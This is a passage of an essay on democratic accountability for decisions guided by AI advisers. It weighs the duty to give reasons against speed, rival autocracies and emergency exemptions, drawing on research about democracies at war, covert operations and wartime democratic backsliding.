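Reiter accepts that secrecy can make victory more likely, for example when a plan depends on surprise or a new weapon. But secrecy also shuts out critics who might have found flaws in the plan. He and Stam blame this for the failure of covert operations such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Comparing covert operations with publicly debated ones is not entirely fair, though, because leaders may choose to act covertly when they know their case is weak.

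Reiter distinguishes covert operations from open wars that a government plans in secret. A leader may hope to deny a failed covert operation, but everyone will see the war, so she still has to answer for the result. The port closure is also public, so a minister who doesn't have to explain it can still lose her job over it, which makes her careful. This works less well for a closure than for a war, because the public can see a defeat but can't tell whether a closure prevented an epidemic.

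Reiter also finds that the need for consent protects a country less when civilian leaders know little about military affairs and follow their generals uncritically. He considers Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon the clearest example. Every leader would be in this position with an adviser whose reasoning nobody can follow.

Public reasons also help a government learn from its mistakes, because evidence can refute a direct reason. If the minister gave direct reasons for a closure that turned out to be a mistake, an inquiry could tell which of her beliefs was wrong. If she had cited only the adviser, the inquiry would learn that the adviser can be wrong but not why, and an autocrat who follows unexplained advice learns no more.

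But giving reasons can make mistakes harder to reverse. *Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao, 2026) models two explanations for why democracies seem less likely to win a war the longer it lasts. One is that their forces fight less well as time passes. The other is that they take a long time to surrender because their leaders would suffer politically for hastily breaking a commitment they made before the war. A minister who had told a detailed story about three infected ports might similarly find it harder to reopen on day four than one who had said she was following a forecast and could now say that it had changed.

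### Whether democracies are too slow

In early January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of public release. In *The 30-Day problem*, the public-policy student Enow reads the order as a sign that democratic governments more widely fear what some strategists call the "democracy speed gap". On this view, China's government can decide on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday, while a democracy has to get through privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight, which can take months or years.

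Enow thinks the gap is real but people exaggerate the advantage. Her main evidence is China's Covid-tracking apps, which she says trapped millions in lockdowns through false positives they had no effective way to challenge. She also thinks democracies can speed up without giving up oversight. The EU sorts AI uses into risk categories in advance so that low-risk systems can start quickly. She suggests that legislatures could also let standing expert bodies make fast technical decisions within set limits, subject to audit.

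Four weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Stam made a similar argument in *Why democracies win more wars than autocracies*. He wrote that slow decisions and divided opinion might seem to put democracies at a disadvantage, but that Russia was already suffering heavy losses against a country many had expected it to beat. The example is mainly about information and judgement, since Russia had chosen when to attack, and it is weak evidence about AI.

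Most of the delay Enow describes comes from buying systems and passing laws, and little comes from giving reasons for particular decisions. A government that had already bought and tested the adviser could use emergency powers to close the port on the day of the warning. The speed gap is therefore a better argument for testing advisers early than for excusing leaders from explaining what they do.

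Giving reasons does take time. Sah notes that more time can make a decision less fallible in some ways, but the delay can also make it less valuable. If good advice in the filter example is worth only half as much by the time the minister has a defence ready, the break-even falls from 91% to 85%. For a disease arriving on Tuesday's ships, a week's delay could make the advice worthless.

### A rival that doesn't wait

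Enow's account of China is fairly reassuring. She says that its researchers censor themselves and that it increasingly struggles to match the best Western models. Noahpinion, writing as Israel and Iran went to war in 2025, argues that China has caught up or nearly caught up in most areas of software and manufacturing, including AI, but also that it has been far more cautious about starting wars since its failed invasion of Vietnam in 1979. If that is right, the strongest autocracy may make fewer of the rash decisions that Reiter and Stam expect of dictators.

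A rival that acts on unexplained advice can make waiting more harmful. Suppose that when a democracy's filter blocks good advice, the rival takes the opportunity, and the democracy loses 10 as well as missing its own gain of 10. The break-even accuracy then falls from 91% to 83%. But this assumes that the rival's advice is good. A rival whose adviser is right 80% of the time loses 2.0 per decision by following everything, and a democracy might do best to let it do so.

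The democracy can also often respond once the rival has moved. A minister may be unable to explain why she expects a neighbour to attack, but when its troops gather at the border, she has a reason everyone can see. The duty to give reasons therefore makes it hard for a government to act before a threat is visible but does little to stop it from responding afterwards. The rival's advantage would be greatest where the first move decides the outcome, as with an attack that disables the democracy's communications, and small where the democracy has time to recover.

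Fear of a rival can also reinforce itself. If each government relaxes its duty to give reasons because it expects the other to act without explanation, both will follow advice that neither would have trusted a year earlier, even though neither adviser has become more reliable.

### Relaxing the duty

Democracies already exempt leaders from giving reasons in emergencies, wars and covert operations because time is short or publicity would be dangerous, not because anybody has shown that the advice is reliable. In the model, an emergency makes acting at once more valuable but does not make the adviser right more often. It may make the adviser right less often, because emergencies tend to be unusual, and the AI weather models did worst on record-breaking weather. Governments are therefore most likely to relax the duty to give reasons when the adviser has the least relevant experience.

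An exemption can also spread to decisions where it isn't justified. In the example, dropping the duty gains 3.1 per decision when the adviser is right 98% of the time, but loses 4.8 per decision when it is right only 80% of the time, so the losses from two decisions of the second kind would outweigh the gains from three of the first. Authorising the adviser in advance for a narrow class of decisions, with an end date, would limit this danger.

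In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) measure what happens when governments at war gain wider freedom. Using data on all conflicts since 1948, they find that the start of a conflict causes a large decline in democracy, which continues for nearly a decade and does not reverse. Governments censor the media, purge judges and suspend constitutions. These measures do not make them more likely to win, and unstable institutions make them less likely to. Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that war lets leaders make changes that would be difficult in peacetime, but does not require autocracy.

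These changes go much further than failing to explain a ten-day closure. The decline also appeared only in certain cases, such as first conflicts, civil wars and deeply divided societies. An established democracy that excused one unexplained order would probably not decline in the same way. The risk seems greater in countries already becoming less democratic. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI helps these governments most, because they can now buy surveillance systems that China took decades to build.

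The decline also appeared only in conflicts that governments won. If something similar is true of emergencies, a closure that seemed to work would do more lasting damage to the duty to give reasons than one that failed. The next minister could cite the apparent success to justify not giving reasons, whereas a failure would lead the legislature to hold an inquiry, after which it might tighten the rules.
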